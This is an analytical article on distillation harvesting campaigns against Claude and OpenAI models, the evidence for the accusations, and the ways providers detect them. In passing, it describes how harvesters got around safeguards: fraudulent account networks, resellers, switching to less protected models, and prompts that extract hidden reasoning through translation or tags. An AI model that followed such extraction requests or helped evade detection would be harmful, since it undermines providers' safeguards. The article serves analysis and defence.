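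There is evidence that harvesters switch to less protected models when safeguards work. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried to collect cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable but gave up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to another American developer's leading model and to Claude Opus 4.6, expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker. This is a single case, and Anthropic is the only source for it, but it fits the game well. One complication is that Opus 4.6 was an older model from Anthropic itself, so a provider that defends only its newest model is in effect still selling to harvesters.

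Anthropic may have refused because it thinks copying costs it more than harvesters pay, or that much of the harm falls on whichever provider the harvester copies. It may also gain in ways the game doesn't include, such as by persuading governments and corporate customers that it takes security seriously. Publishing its methods makes sense in a coordination game, because other providers are more likely to refuse if they know that a competitor already does and that the defences work. Anthropic says early evidence shows that its new methods cut the amount of data that harvesters obtained by around 90 to 99%.

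Even if the American providers coordinated, other teachers would still be available. In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and has worked on the open Olmo models, suggests that models with open weights may be easier to distil from. He says the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising model rather than the strongest one. If so, the real outcome when every provider refuses is somewhat worse than the 0 assigned in the game.

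### DeepSeek's 5.6 million dollars

DeepSeek gave 5.6 million dollars as the training cost of its V3 model, from which it then built R1. This is the best-known figure in the argument over how much copying saves, and many people took it as the price of matching OpenAI. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data that DeepSeek acquired by harvesting.

As a statement about one training run, the figure holds up. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* reconstructs it from DeepSeek's technical report. Training on each trillion tokens took about 180,000 chip-hours, and the dataset had 14.8 trillion tokens:

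$$14.8 \times 180{,}000 \approx 2.66 \text{ million chip-hours}$$

At 2 dollars an hour, this comes to about 5.3 million dollars.

DeepSeek's own report said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. For this reason the investor Gavin Baker, quoted in Fortune (2025) that January, called the 6-million-dollar price people were attaching to R1 wildly misleading. He thought a developer could train such a model for that sum only if it had already spent hundreds of millions on research and had access to much larger clusters. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated the cost of DeepSeek's servers at about 1.6 billion dollars and the cost of operating them at 944 million. DeepSeek shared its chips with the trading firm High-Flyer, so not all of this went on AI research.

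The agencies' objection is different, and they don't estimate the missing amount. If they mean what DeepSeek paid for queries, it may have been small. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1 into other models. At $10 per million, that many tokens would cost $40,000. If they mean what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data without a rival's model, the amount could be far larger than $5.6 million, but nobody outside the company could easily calculate it.

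The agencies' list of sources also doesn't fit the dates well. They say DeepSeek used a dozen American models to train R1 and V3, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, well before any of those three existed. The agencies may have meant later updates sold under the same names. But the newer models on the list cannot have made the original training run cheaper, which leaves GPT-4 and its variants as the possible sources. The accusation about 2024 may still be true, but the list is weak evidence for it.

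### How much copying saves

Beyond disputing one figure, the agencies say that harvesting significantly shortens development and reduces spending. They call it the "core" of Chinese companies' AI strategy, "not merely a supplement". TechRadar reported that the Chinese Embassy in Washington has denied American accusations of this kind, saying that Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property.

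Epoch AI has estimated how much computing distillation saves. Qwen models distilled from R1 needed several times less initial training than comparable models to reach a given GPQA score, and orders of magnitude less for MATH. Results on one benchmark can overstate a distilled model's ability, so Epoch also looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only one of the reasons. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which Epoch treats as a distilled model, only about 56% of the time. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing a developer needs several times over, but probably not tenfold. A threefold saving would reduce a tenfold computing disadvantage to a little over threefold.

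Lambert is more sceptical. In Interconnects, he judged the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek negligible. He thought the Moonshot and MiniMax harvests were large enough to improve a model meaningfully, since Olmo 3 used a 20-billion-token fine-tuning dataset and one ten times that size would be reasonable. But he doubted they were crucial. Developers have often found that training on a stronger model's outputs makes a model worse, and using them well is itself a research problem. Most importantly, the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, where another model's text can't replace a model's own attempts.

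By the summer Lambert thought distillation was losing importance. He still considered it very useful for a developer entering a new field, such as advanced physics, where a rival's answers can provide the first training examples. He said the developer then moves on to more data, filtering and a great deal of reinforcement learning. The Zyphra researcher likewise says that distilled data mostly gives a model a start, and that reinforcement learning with checkable tasks produces the big improvements.

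But harvesting can feed that stage too. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu had Claude write tasks, supply solutions and build the tests. Anthropic also says that distillation in its own experiments significantly improved coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the harvesters collected.

Lambert's argument from small numbers now looks weaker. Anthropic has since counted 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek in two weeks of July, about 80 times the total he called negligible. He is more convincing about the agencies' allegation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. He thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to matter. Anthropic's September report provides little support for the allegation, since it says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and it attributes the attempt on Fable it describes to Zhipu.

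Everyone in this dispute has something at stake. Anthropic wants protection from cheaper competitors, and Lambert builds open models that a crackdown could harm. A several-fold saving in computing seems the most reasonable estimate for now, with larger savings on narrow skills and smaller ones for developers that already have good data and their own reinforcement learning.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

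Chinese models have trailed the leading American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security, although the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14%. Harvesting is an obvious possible explanation for why the gap stays so small.

Output harvesting is only one possible explanation for how rivals keep up. Researchers also publish their methods, change jobs and talk, and several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Chinese developers have made notable improvements of their own, such as DeepSeek's more efficient design for the part of a model that tracks context. They have also had more computing power than the official rules suggest. A senior American official said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled chips. Epoch AI thinks the gap in ability has stayed roughly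 constant mainly because the gap in computing power has too.

The earliest harvesting campaigns the agencies can show date from late 2024, which allows a weak test. If Chinese models were already about as close to American ones before then, harvesting can't fully explain how close they are, though it may have stopped the gap from widening as American spending grew. A better test may come in 2027. If harvesting matters a great deal, and Anthropic's defences work as well as it says, Chinese models trained since October 2026 should fall further behind in the skills that had been harvested mainly from Claude. That result would still be hard to interpret if harvesters had moved to other providers or the supply of chips had changed.

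How much a developer's progress depends on harvesting matters for export controls. When R1 appeared, some people concluded that clever engineering had made the controls pointless. Anthropic disagrees, arguing that the rapid progress depended in significant part on American models and that harvesting at scale itself takes advanced chips. On this view, the controls work better than they appear to, but harvesting leaves a gap in them. Just Security similarly describes harvesting as a way around the controls through software, and recommends sanctions that would cut the accused companies off from chips.

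Lambert also thinks chip restrictions would have far more effect than attempts to stop distillation, but for nearly the opposite reason. He considers harvesting less important and almost impossible to prevent completely. So people who disagree about how much harvesting matters can still agree on controlling chips, though they disagree about how much effort to spend on protecting outputs.

Interconnected doubts that cutting off harvesters would hold China back for long, because an industry that produces training data is much easier to build than the machines that make advanced chips, and demand would soon create one. It also suggests that letting some copying continue might keep Chinese developers dependent, since a student model can't surpass its teacher. That last argument is weak, because a student that goes on to reinforcement learning has no fixed limit. Lambert also points out that Anthropic's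 Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation.

### Cheaper models and who pays for them

Copying also benefits customers. R1 cost 93% less to use through an API than OpenAI's o1, according to the analysis that Fortune quoted, and anyone could download it. Harvesting doesn't explain all of that saving, because much of the price depends on how efficiently a model runs. But if harvesting helped DeepSeek reach o1's level, some of the benefit to customers came from OpenAI's research. Just Security calls the release of such models a subsidy to the world market at American developers' expense. The same subsidy lowers bills for customers such as hospitals and small software companies.

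Western developers benefit as well. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, says that Chinese companies allegedly extract abilities from American models and release them in open-weight models, which Western companies then lawfully train on. The American providers' terms forbid those companies from training on the American models directly. Sequoia also says that distillation does not explain all of China's lead in open models. Interconnects raises the concern that a crackdown broad enough to reach these models would hurt Western academics and small companies most, because they have no immediate substitute and a new one would take at least six months to build and win users.

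However, providers argue that free copying would leave them less reason to invest in the next model. Copying has not visibly discouraged them so far, since American companies are building data centres on a scale that Epoch AI compares with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Without copying, they might have invested more, or in different things, such as models they never offer through an API.

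Licensing could preserve some of the benefits while paying the providers. In the two-provider game, the harvester pays 4 and causes losses of 6, so a fee above 6, split between the providers, would satisfy all three if the data were worth that much to the buyer. An American startup and an American provider could make such a deal now. A deal with the Chinese companies is much less likely, because the providers bar them as customers and the US government objects to the transfer at any price.

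## Documented harvesting campaigns and the evidence for them

Most public accusations of output harvesting come from Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government, and nearly all of them concern Chinese companies. A complete case would show that a company's staff used a rival's model (access), saved its outputs (collection), and trained a model on them (training). A provider can often show access from its own records, but it usually has to infer collection and training.

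False identities are weaker evidence of harvesting here than they may seem, because a Chinese developer that only wants to benchmark Claude also has to conceal who it is. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. According to CyberScoop, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it wrote that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol but outperformed the other models it had tested. Unless Moonshot took its rivals' scores from someone else, it had probably queried Claude through an account that Anthropic would have closed.

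### Early suspicions about DeepSeek

The accusations go back to the release of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 in January 2025. In a television interview that month, cited in Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of this. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024. None of them published the evidence. If Microsoft was right, the timing is consistent with distillation, because DeepSeek was then finishing V3, the model it built R1 from. But a large download shows that someone had access to the models and probably collected their outputs, not that DeepSeek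 trained on those outputs.

DeepSeek replied in September 2025, when the journal Nature published the company's paper on R1. Its researchers denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, but accepted that the web pages they had used contained answers written by OpenAI's models. R1's resemblance to ChatGPT therefore doesn't show whether the training was deliberate. The denial concerned OpenAI, but later accusations also involve Claude, Gemini and Grok.

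OpenAI has since told a House committee that DeepSeek employees wrote code to access American models and obtain their outputs, according to Just Security. This is somewhat better evidence of collection, although benchmarking scripts do the same.

### Anthropic's first three cases

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It gave separate grounds for identifying each company.

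| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Basis for identifying the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers that avoid censored topics | Request metadata that led to individual researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

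Request metadata is information that accompanies a request, such as its time and origin. Anthropic also compared internet addresses, and in some cases other companies told it they had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions, but outsiders can't check them because it did not publish the underlying records. If Anthropic matched the accounts to the right researchers, that is good evidence that people at DeepSeek used Claude, but much weaker evidence of what DeepSeek did with the answers.

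DeepSeek used its accounts to ask Claude for politically safe versions of questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. Such requests seem unlikely to help anyone measure Claude, but the results could help train a chatbot that has to comply with Chinese censorship rules.

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax's rapid switch to a newly released Claude model is consistent with harvesting, but also with almost every other use. A harvester would want the best available teacher, but benchmarkers also hurry to test new models, and engineers switch their coding tools to them. The volume of 13 million exchanges is stronger evidence against benchmarking. The campaign's match with MiniMax's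 product plans is some evidence of training, though a company preparing a release also does a lot of testing and programming.

The number of accounts is also hard to interpret. All three companies used resellers, which spread requests across many accounts on Anthropic's API and on cloud platforms that sell Claude. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed harvesting requests with those of unrelated customers. If that network supplied most of the 24,000 accounts, many of them probably also served those customers.

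### Alibaba and the campaigns of 2026

In June Anthropic accused Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that makes the Qwen models, of the largest known campaign against Claude. The alleged campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to a security newsletter (Uren, 2026), and involved 28.8 million interactions through 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to CyberScoop. Piyush Sharma, who runs the security company Tuskira, told CyberScoop that at this volume "the goal was clearly replication". The volume alone doesn't rule out the use of Claude for ordinary programming, especially at a company as large as Alibaba.

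By September, Anthropic had a much higher total for Alibaba and had attributed campaigns to several other companies. The daily averages below assume that Alibaba and Moonshot were active throughout the three months.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
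| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The June and September figures for Alibaba cover periods that overlap by five weeks. Even if all 28.8 million interactions in the June figure fell within the overlap, Alibaba would have had to send another 122 million between 6 June and the end of July to reach the September figure. That is 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the campaign Anthropic described in June. Either the harvesting more than tripled around the time Anthropic exposed it, or Anthropic later connected more traffic to Alibaba. In that case, the total depends heavily on how Anthropic groups accounts, which is difficult because some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

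The September report contains better evidence of collection and training than the February post did, apparently because several developers also used Claude for later stages of the work. The clearest example of collection is Zhipu, which Anthropic says recorded Claude's reasoning and sent it back to Claude to be tidied up for use as training data. Sending it back would have required saving it first. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges of this kind over ten days in June, through 273 fraudulent accounts. It also says that most of the 3 million exchanges it attributes to Zhipu in the same ten days were for cleaning harvested outputs. That would be at least 1.5 million, about twice the first count, so Anthropic may have included other kinds of cleaning. The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to the number of training examples, since one example may pass through Claude several times.

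Anthropic says only that Zhipu "likely" used the outputs throughout its training process. Its evidence against SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, is more direct. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, then used Claude to write the software for distilling them and to launch and monitor the training runs. If Anthropic read those sessions correctly, it could observe the training, which a provider normally can't do. But it gives no total for the transcripts, and SenseTime may not have sent Claude any of the original requests itself.

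Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but does not explain how it knows. Each harvesting request carried the same fixed text, which would have helped Anthropic group the requests. Alibaba's staff also used Claude to research model design and build reinforcement learning environments. Engineers who ask Claude for help with training code may reveal much about what they are training, so Anthropic could well have seen evidence that it did not publish. But this other work also means that an unknown share of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges may have been ordinary research and programming.

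### Customers who received Claude's answers unawares

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It showed Claude's answers to people who thought they were using Kimi. DeepSeek did something similar to selected customers who used its models through outside coding tools, such as Claude Code.

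A company could forward requests to Claude without harvesting the exchanges, if it did so only because it was short of chips or because Claude gave better answers, and saved nothing. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them to train its models, and that DeepSeek built a similar system. Forwarding gives a harvester varied, realistic questions from real customers, which are otherwise laborious to write.

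The examples in Anthropic's report show how much of the requests' content the company could read. One user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, believed he was using Kimi when he asked whether a person under camera surveillance was behaving abnormally. Another Kimi user revealed working passwords or keys belonging to several large Chinese companies. These details make it plausible that the requests came from real Kimi users, but they can't show what Moonshot kept. Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told its customers that it was sending their requests elsewhere.

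According to Anthropic, Xiaomi saved customers' sessions with its own MiMo models and later replayed them to Claude to produce training data, but did not pass Claude's answers to the customers. Anthropic says most of this activity began as a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro was ending, and suggests that Xiaomi may have offered the trial to gather material. The timing is weak evidence of that motive, because companies often give away a new model to win users.

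The new evidence against MiniMax is also circumstantial. Anthropic says MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax created the reseller to collect conversations for training. The secrecy and the choice of models make this a reasonable suspicion, but the motive could also have been profit, since many people in China want access to American models.

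### OpenAI's case against Moonshot

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI described a campaign that had tried to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company noticed low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign, there were more than 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all the activity was related.

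The campaign was small compared with those Anthropic reported. Over the two busiest days, requests averaged about four per user, fewer than many people send in a single conversation. But even a small number of reasoning traces is valuable. If every request had succeeded, the operators would have had 16 times as many traces as *s1* used.

OpenAI says that the operators did not break its encryption, enter a database or gain direct access to users' stored conversations. It calls their activity "consistent with" adversarial distillation, which is appropriately cautious. The requests show that the operators had access and tried to get material that OpenAI withholds. It is fair to infer that they collected the results, because someone who coordinates thousands of such requests presumably wants to keep what they return. The figures don't show that anyone trained a model on those results.

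The link to Moonshot is harder to assess. Johnson observed that OpenAI's post includes no technical evidence or reasoning for the attribution, and OpenAI said it was withholding further details "for security reasons". That may be sensible, since a detailed explanation could help the operators avoid detection next time, but it means readers have to trust OpenAI, a direct competitor of Moonshot. The extraction method can't identify Moonshot by itself, because outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, and Anthropic says both Moonshot and DeepSeek used a similar method on Claude.

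Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The activity that OpenAI described peaked eight days later, so it can hardly have contributed much to that model, but Moonshot could have used the traces for a later one.

After K3's release, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation and of using banned Nvidia chips. Hours later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Most of the suspicious activity OpenAI counted in the campaign it described in September came after K3 was public, so that campaign doesn't establish whether K3 was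 trained on OpenAI's outputs.

### Six companies in one advisory

Kratsios had made a more general accusation in April, telling federal agencies in a memo that mostly China-based actors were using proxy accounts to extract American models' capabilities, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI in September named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu), and listed models that each had allegedly distilled. The agencies think the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, a weaker claim than saying it ordered them.

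The advisory alleges that the companies used the providers' own APIs, cloud platforms, services that combine many developers' models, and the resellers known as "transfer stations", and that they bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. All of these means of access would work equally well for programming or benchmarking.

The agencies make unusually definite claims about training. They say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Most of the twelve did not exist when DeepSeek released the original versions of R1 and V3, but the agencies may have meant the updates it released during 2025. The table compares the release dates.

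| Model on the agencies' list | Public release | First DeepSeek release after it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Original V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Original V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | R1 update, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1 update, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
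| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, late 2025 |

The remaining two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not OpenAI product names. OpenAI released GPT-4o mini in July 2024 and GPT-4.1 mini and nano in April 2025. At most three of the twelve models could therefore have helped train the original V3 and R1.

Even if the agencies meant the updated versions, some dates don't fit. Claude Sonnet 4 came out six days before the May update to R1, which is very little time to collect outputs, train on them and test the result. Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 all appeared after the middle of 2025, so DeepSeek can't have distilled them within the period the advisory gives, whichever of its own models it was training. Either the period or the list is wrong. Most likely, the agencies combined evidence about several DeepSeek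 models and summarised it carelessly, in which case the underlying evidence may be better than the summary.

The entry for MiniMax has a similar problem with dates. The advisory says MiniMax improved its M2 model in late 2025 with abilities distilled from models including Gemini 3 Pro, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, and Google didn't release Gemini 3 Pro until November. Again, a later version of M2 would fit. The dates for StepFun are consistent. The agencies say it distilled models such as GPT-5.2 between late 2025 and early 2026 for its Step 4 model, and GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025.

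Moonshot's list has different faults. It includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone download, use and modify the model. Moonshot could have run it on its own computers without an OpenAI account. Training on its outputs would be authorised distillation under the Frontier Model Forum's definition, so the model does not belong on a list of malicious extraction. The list also names "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana" as separate models, although the second is a nickname for the first. It includes GPT-3, although OpenAI retired the original GPT-3 models in January 2024 and the agencies date Moonshot's campaign from mid-2025.

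These errors suggest that someone compiled the list from model names found in data or software, without checking whether each use was unauthorised. A developer's files could contain those names for many reasons. For example, an evaluation script would name every model it tests, and a public dataset might record which model wrote each answer. The agencies make some more specific claims, such as that Moonshot used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2, and that claim is consistent with the dates. But they don't explain how they know, and their lists of models and skills don't include the number of requests or accounts for each company.

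The advisory's agreement with the companies' reports is also weaker support than it seems, because Anthropic has shared technical indicators with the authorities since at least February and the agencies may be relying partly on its evidence. Both the agencies and Anthropic accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu, but only the agencies accuse StepFun, and only Anthropic accuses Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies describe distillation by Alibaba in late 2025, while Anthropic's totals for Alibaba begin in the spring of 2026, so the two accounts cover different periods.

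### Replies from Moonshot and Beijing

Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment before CyberScoop published its July article about Kimi K3. China's Ministry of Commerce first responded directly to the accusations against Moonshot after K3's release, when the US government was threatening investigations and sanctions. The ministry said the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and warned that China would take "all necessary measures" to protect its interests, CTech reported. On September 9, it rejected that month's advisory in similar terms. It called distillation a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

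CSET points out that the ministry's first statement denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. These claims are compatible, but the second does little to support the first. The accusers object to distillation without permission and through false accounts, which the ministry's defence of the technique doesn't address.

The ministry has a better point about factual grounds, at least on the published evidence. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has released records that an outsider could check, and the advisory contains visible mistakes. But Anthropic has published a good deal of detail, including account numbers, dates and descriptions of the requests. A company that had not done what Anthropic describes could answer specific claims. Moonshot, for example, could say whether it ever presented Claude's answers to its customers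 as Kimi's.

American companies also distil Chinese models. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to fine-tune its Inkling model. The article also quotes Florian Brand, an engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, who thinks the concerns about distillation are largely overblown because it is only a small part of training. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5's weights under a permissive licence, so Thinking Machines is not a good example of what the Chinese companies are accused of. Musk's admission that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models is a closer parallel. It is sworn testimony from the company's founder, which is more direct evidence of training than the public has for most of the Chinese cases.

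## Detecting harvesting in traffic and in finished models

Providers say they found most of the alleged campaigns in their own traffic. They can look for harvesting in the wording of a request, in an account's behaviour over time, and in links between accounts. Once a suspected company has released its model, providers can also search it for traces of their own models. Such traces may show that the company trained on the providers' outputs, which traffic alone does not show.

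### Signals in traffic

*DistillGuard* holds that a provider cannot distinguish a harvester's request from a legitimate one. This is fair for ordinary questions, but attempts to obtain a provider's hidden reasoning are easier to recognise. Anthropic blocks these attempts with a two-stage classifier, a program that sorts requests into categories. 许 reports that the classifier has stopped requests to translate Claude's earlier reasoning into another language or to write it inside particular tags. OpenAI also checks what its models produce. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, explains that OpenAI's classifiers scan the text a model passes to outside tools, where hidden reasoning can leak.

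An ordinary benchmark needs only the final answers for scoring, so an attempt to extract hidden reasoning is one of the few things in a single request that is evidence against benchmarking. A request to show the working in the answer is not evidence against it, because benchmarkers routinely ask for that. Some customers want the hidden reasoning but don't plan to train a model on it. O'Shei argues that people who run long automated jobs need it to notice when a model has stopped following instructions. Safety testers use it to look for deception.

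Anthropic lists three hallmarks of harvesting that show up over longer periods of activity: huge volume in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that closely matches what is most valuable for training. A benchmark of 500 competition problems, with four attempts at each, has all three on a smaller scale.

Because harvesters often spread their requests over many accounts, providers also look for links between accounts. Anthropic saw identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing in the traffic it attributed to DeepSeek. These suggested that someone was spreading the load to work faster and avoid detection. Anthropic found Moonshot's campaign harder to recognise as one operation because it used several types of account.

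Honest testers can produce some of these links too. When a provider releases a new model, many researchers may run the same public benchmark on it that day with the same free software. The provider then receives near-identical prompts from unrelated accounts. Those accounts will rarely share a credit card, so a payment link is better evidence of harvesting than timing or wording. However, a university might pay for all its researchers' accounts.

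| Level | Signal | Does an honest benchmark run trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| One request | Asks for step-by-step working | Often |
| One request | Tries to extract hidden reasoning | Rarely, except in safety tests |
| One account | Sends many requests in a short time | Yes |
| One account | Repeats prompts or a fixed template | Yes |
| One account | Concentrates on one skill | Yes, if the benchmark does |
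| Several accounts | Send near-identical prompts | Yes, if testers use the same public benchmark |
| Several accounts | Are active at the same times | Sometimes, especially after a release |
| Several accounts | Share a payment method under unrelated names | Rarely, unless the tester is hiding its identity |

After linking a group of accounts, a provider can close them all together. OpenAI bans whole networks and closes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack, according to 许. In two hours, a harvester sending one request per second could still make 7,200 requests, although the classifier would presumably block some of them.

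Group bans can affect people who harvested nothing, such as programmers who bought cheap access from the same reseller. They have probably broken the provider's rules too, but for a different reason. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because fraudsters most often used these routes to open accounts. Many independent testers presumably use the same routes.

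### Why half the flags can be wrong

Harvesters are rare among a provider's customers, so even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose a provider has one million accounts, and 1,000 of them harvest. Its detector catches 90% of the harvesters and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other accounts. It therefore flags 900 harvesters and 999 others, because 0.1% of 999,000 is 999. Fewer than half of the flags are right:

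$$\frac{900}{900 + 999} \approx 47\%$$

Catching all 1,000 harvesters would raise the share of correct flags only to 50%, while reducing the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 90%. The share also depends on how many harvesters there are. With 100 instead of 1,000, about 8% of the original detector's flags would be correct. A provider doesn't know the number of harvesters in advance, so it has to investigate a sample of flagged accounts to estimate what share of its flags are correct.

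The 999 wrong flags are unlikely to be spread evenly across honest customers. Suppose 2,000 of the honest accounts run benchmarks, and the detector flags 40% of them but only 0.02% of the rest. It would then flag 800 benchmarkers and about 199 others, for the same total of 999. The provider could truthfully report a false positive rate of 0.1% even though its detector flags 40% of honest benchmarkers.

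The same calculation in odds shows why this matters:

$$\frac{900}{999} = \frac{1{,}000}{999{,}000} \times \frac{0.9}{0.001}$$

A flag multiplies the odds that an account is a harvester by a likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more often harvesters trigger the flag than other accounts do. The ratio is 900 when harvesters are compared with all other accounts, but 2.25 (0.9 divided by 0.4) when they are compared with benchmarkers alone. The flag is therefore strong evidence that an account is unusual, but weak evidence that it harvests rather than benchmarks.

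A second check normally makes detection much more accurate. If it catches 90% of the harvesters already flagged and clears 99% of the honest accounts, 810 harvesters and about 10 others remain. But this works only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the second check measures volume, it may flag all 800 benchmarkers again. That would leave 810 harvesters and about 802 others, so about half of the flagged accounts would still not be harvesters. A check of payment records would probably do better, because most benchmarkers have no reason to hide who is paying.

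### Errors per request and errors per account

Anthropic's classifier produces fewer than 0.1% false positives, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). This looks like the rate in the example above, but Anthropic's figure is for requests and the example is about accounts. An account that sends many requests gives the classifier many chances to make a mistake. If each honest request has a chance $f$ of a wrong flag, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in $n$ requests is

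$$1-(1-f)^n$$

With $f$ at 0.1%, the chance that an honest account gets at least one false flag is 1% for 10 requests, about 10% for 100, and 86% for a 2,000-request benchmark. A provider that banned accounts after a single flag would therefore ban most honest users who run such a benchmark. If it waited for ten flags, it would ban only about one in 20,000 of them. The false-positive rate per account can thus be far higher or far lower than the rate per request, depending on the provider's rule for banning flagged accounts.

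In practice the classifier's mistakes are correlated, because a benchmark script usually puts the same instructions around every problem. If those instructions resemble an extraction attempt, the classifier may flag all 2,000 requests, and requiring ten flags before acting would not protect the benchmarker.

Harvesters also send more than their share of requests, so a detector looks more precise when a provider counts requests instead of accounts. Suppose harvesters hold one account in a thousand but send one request in a hundred. If a classifier catches 90% of their requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about 90% of the requests it flags would come from harvesters. The account detector had the same two rates, but only 47% of the accounts it flagged belonged to harvesters.

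Finally, the classifier detects attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, which are only one form of harvesting. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would miss a harvester that only collects finished answers or uses Claude as a grader. The low false positive rate is good for most customers, but it does not measure a benchmarker's risk of losing an account.

Anthropic sets stricter usage limits for accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning, rather than banning them immediately, 许 reports. A customer can recover from stricter limits more easily than from a closed account. Radar Digital notes that legitimate customers may have to pay for a blocked request even though they receive no answer. For a benchmark, two missing answers in 2,000 would hardly matter, but a whole category of blocked questions would distort the score.

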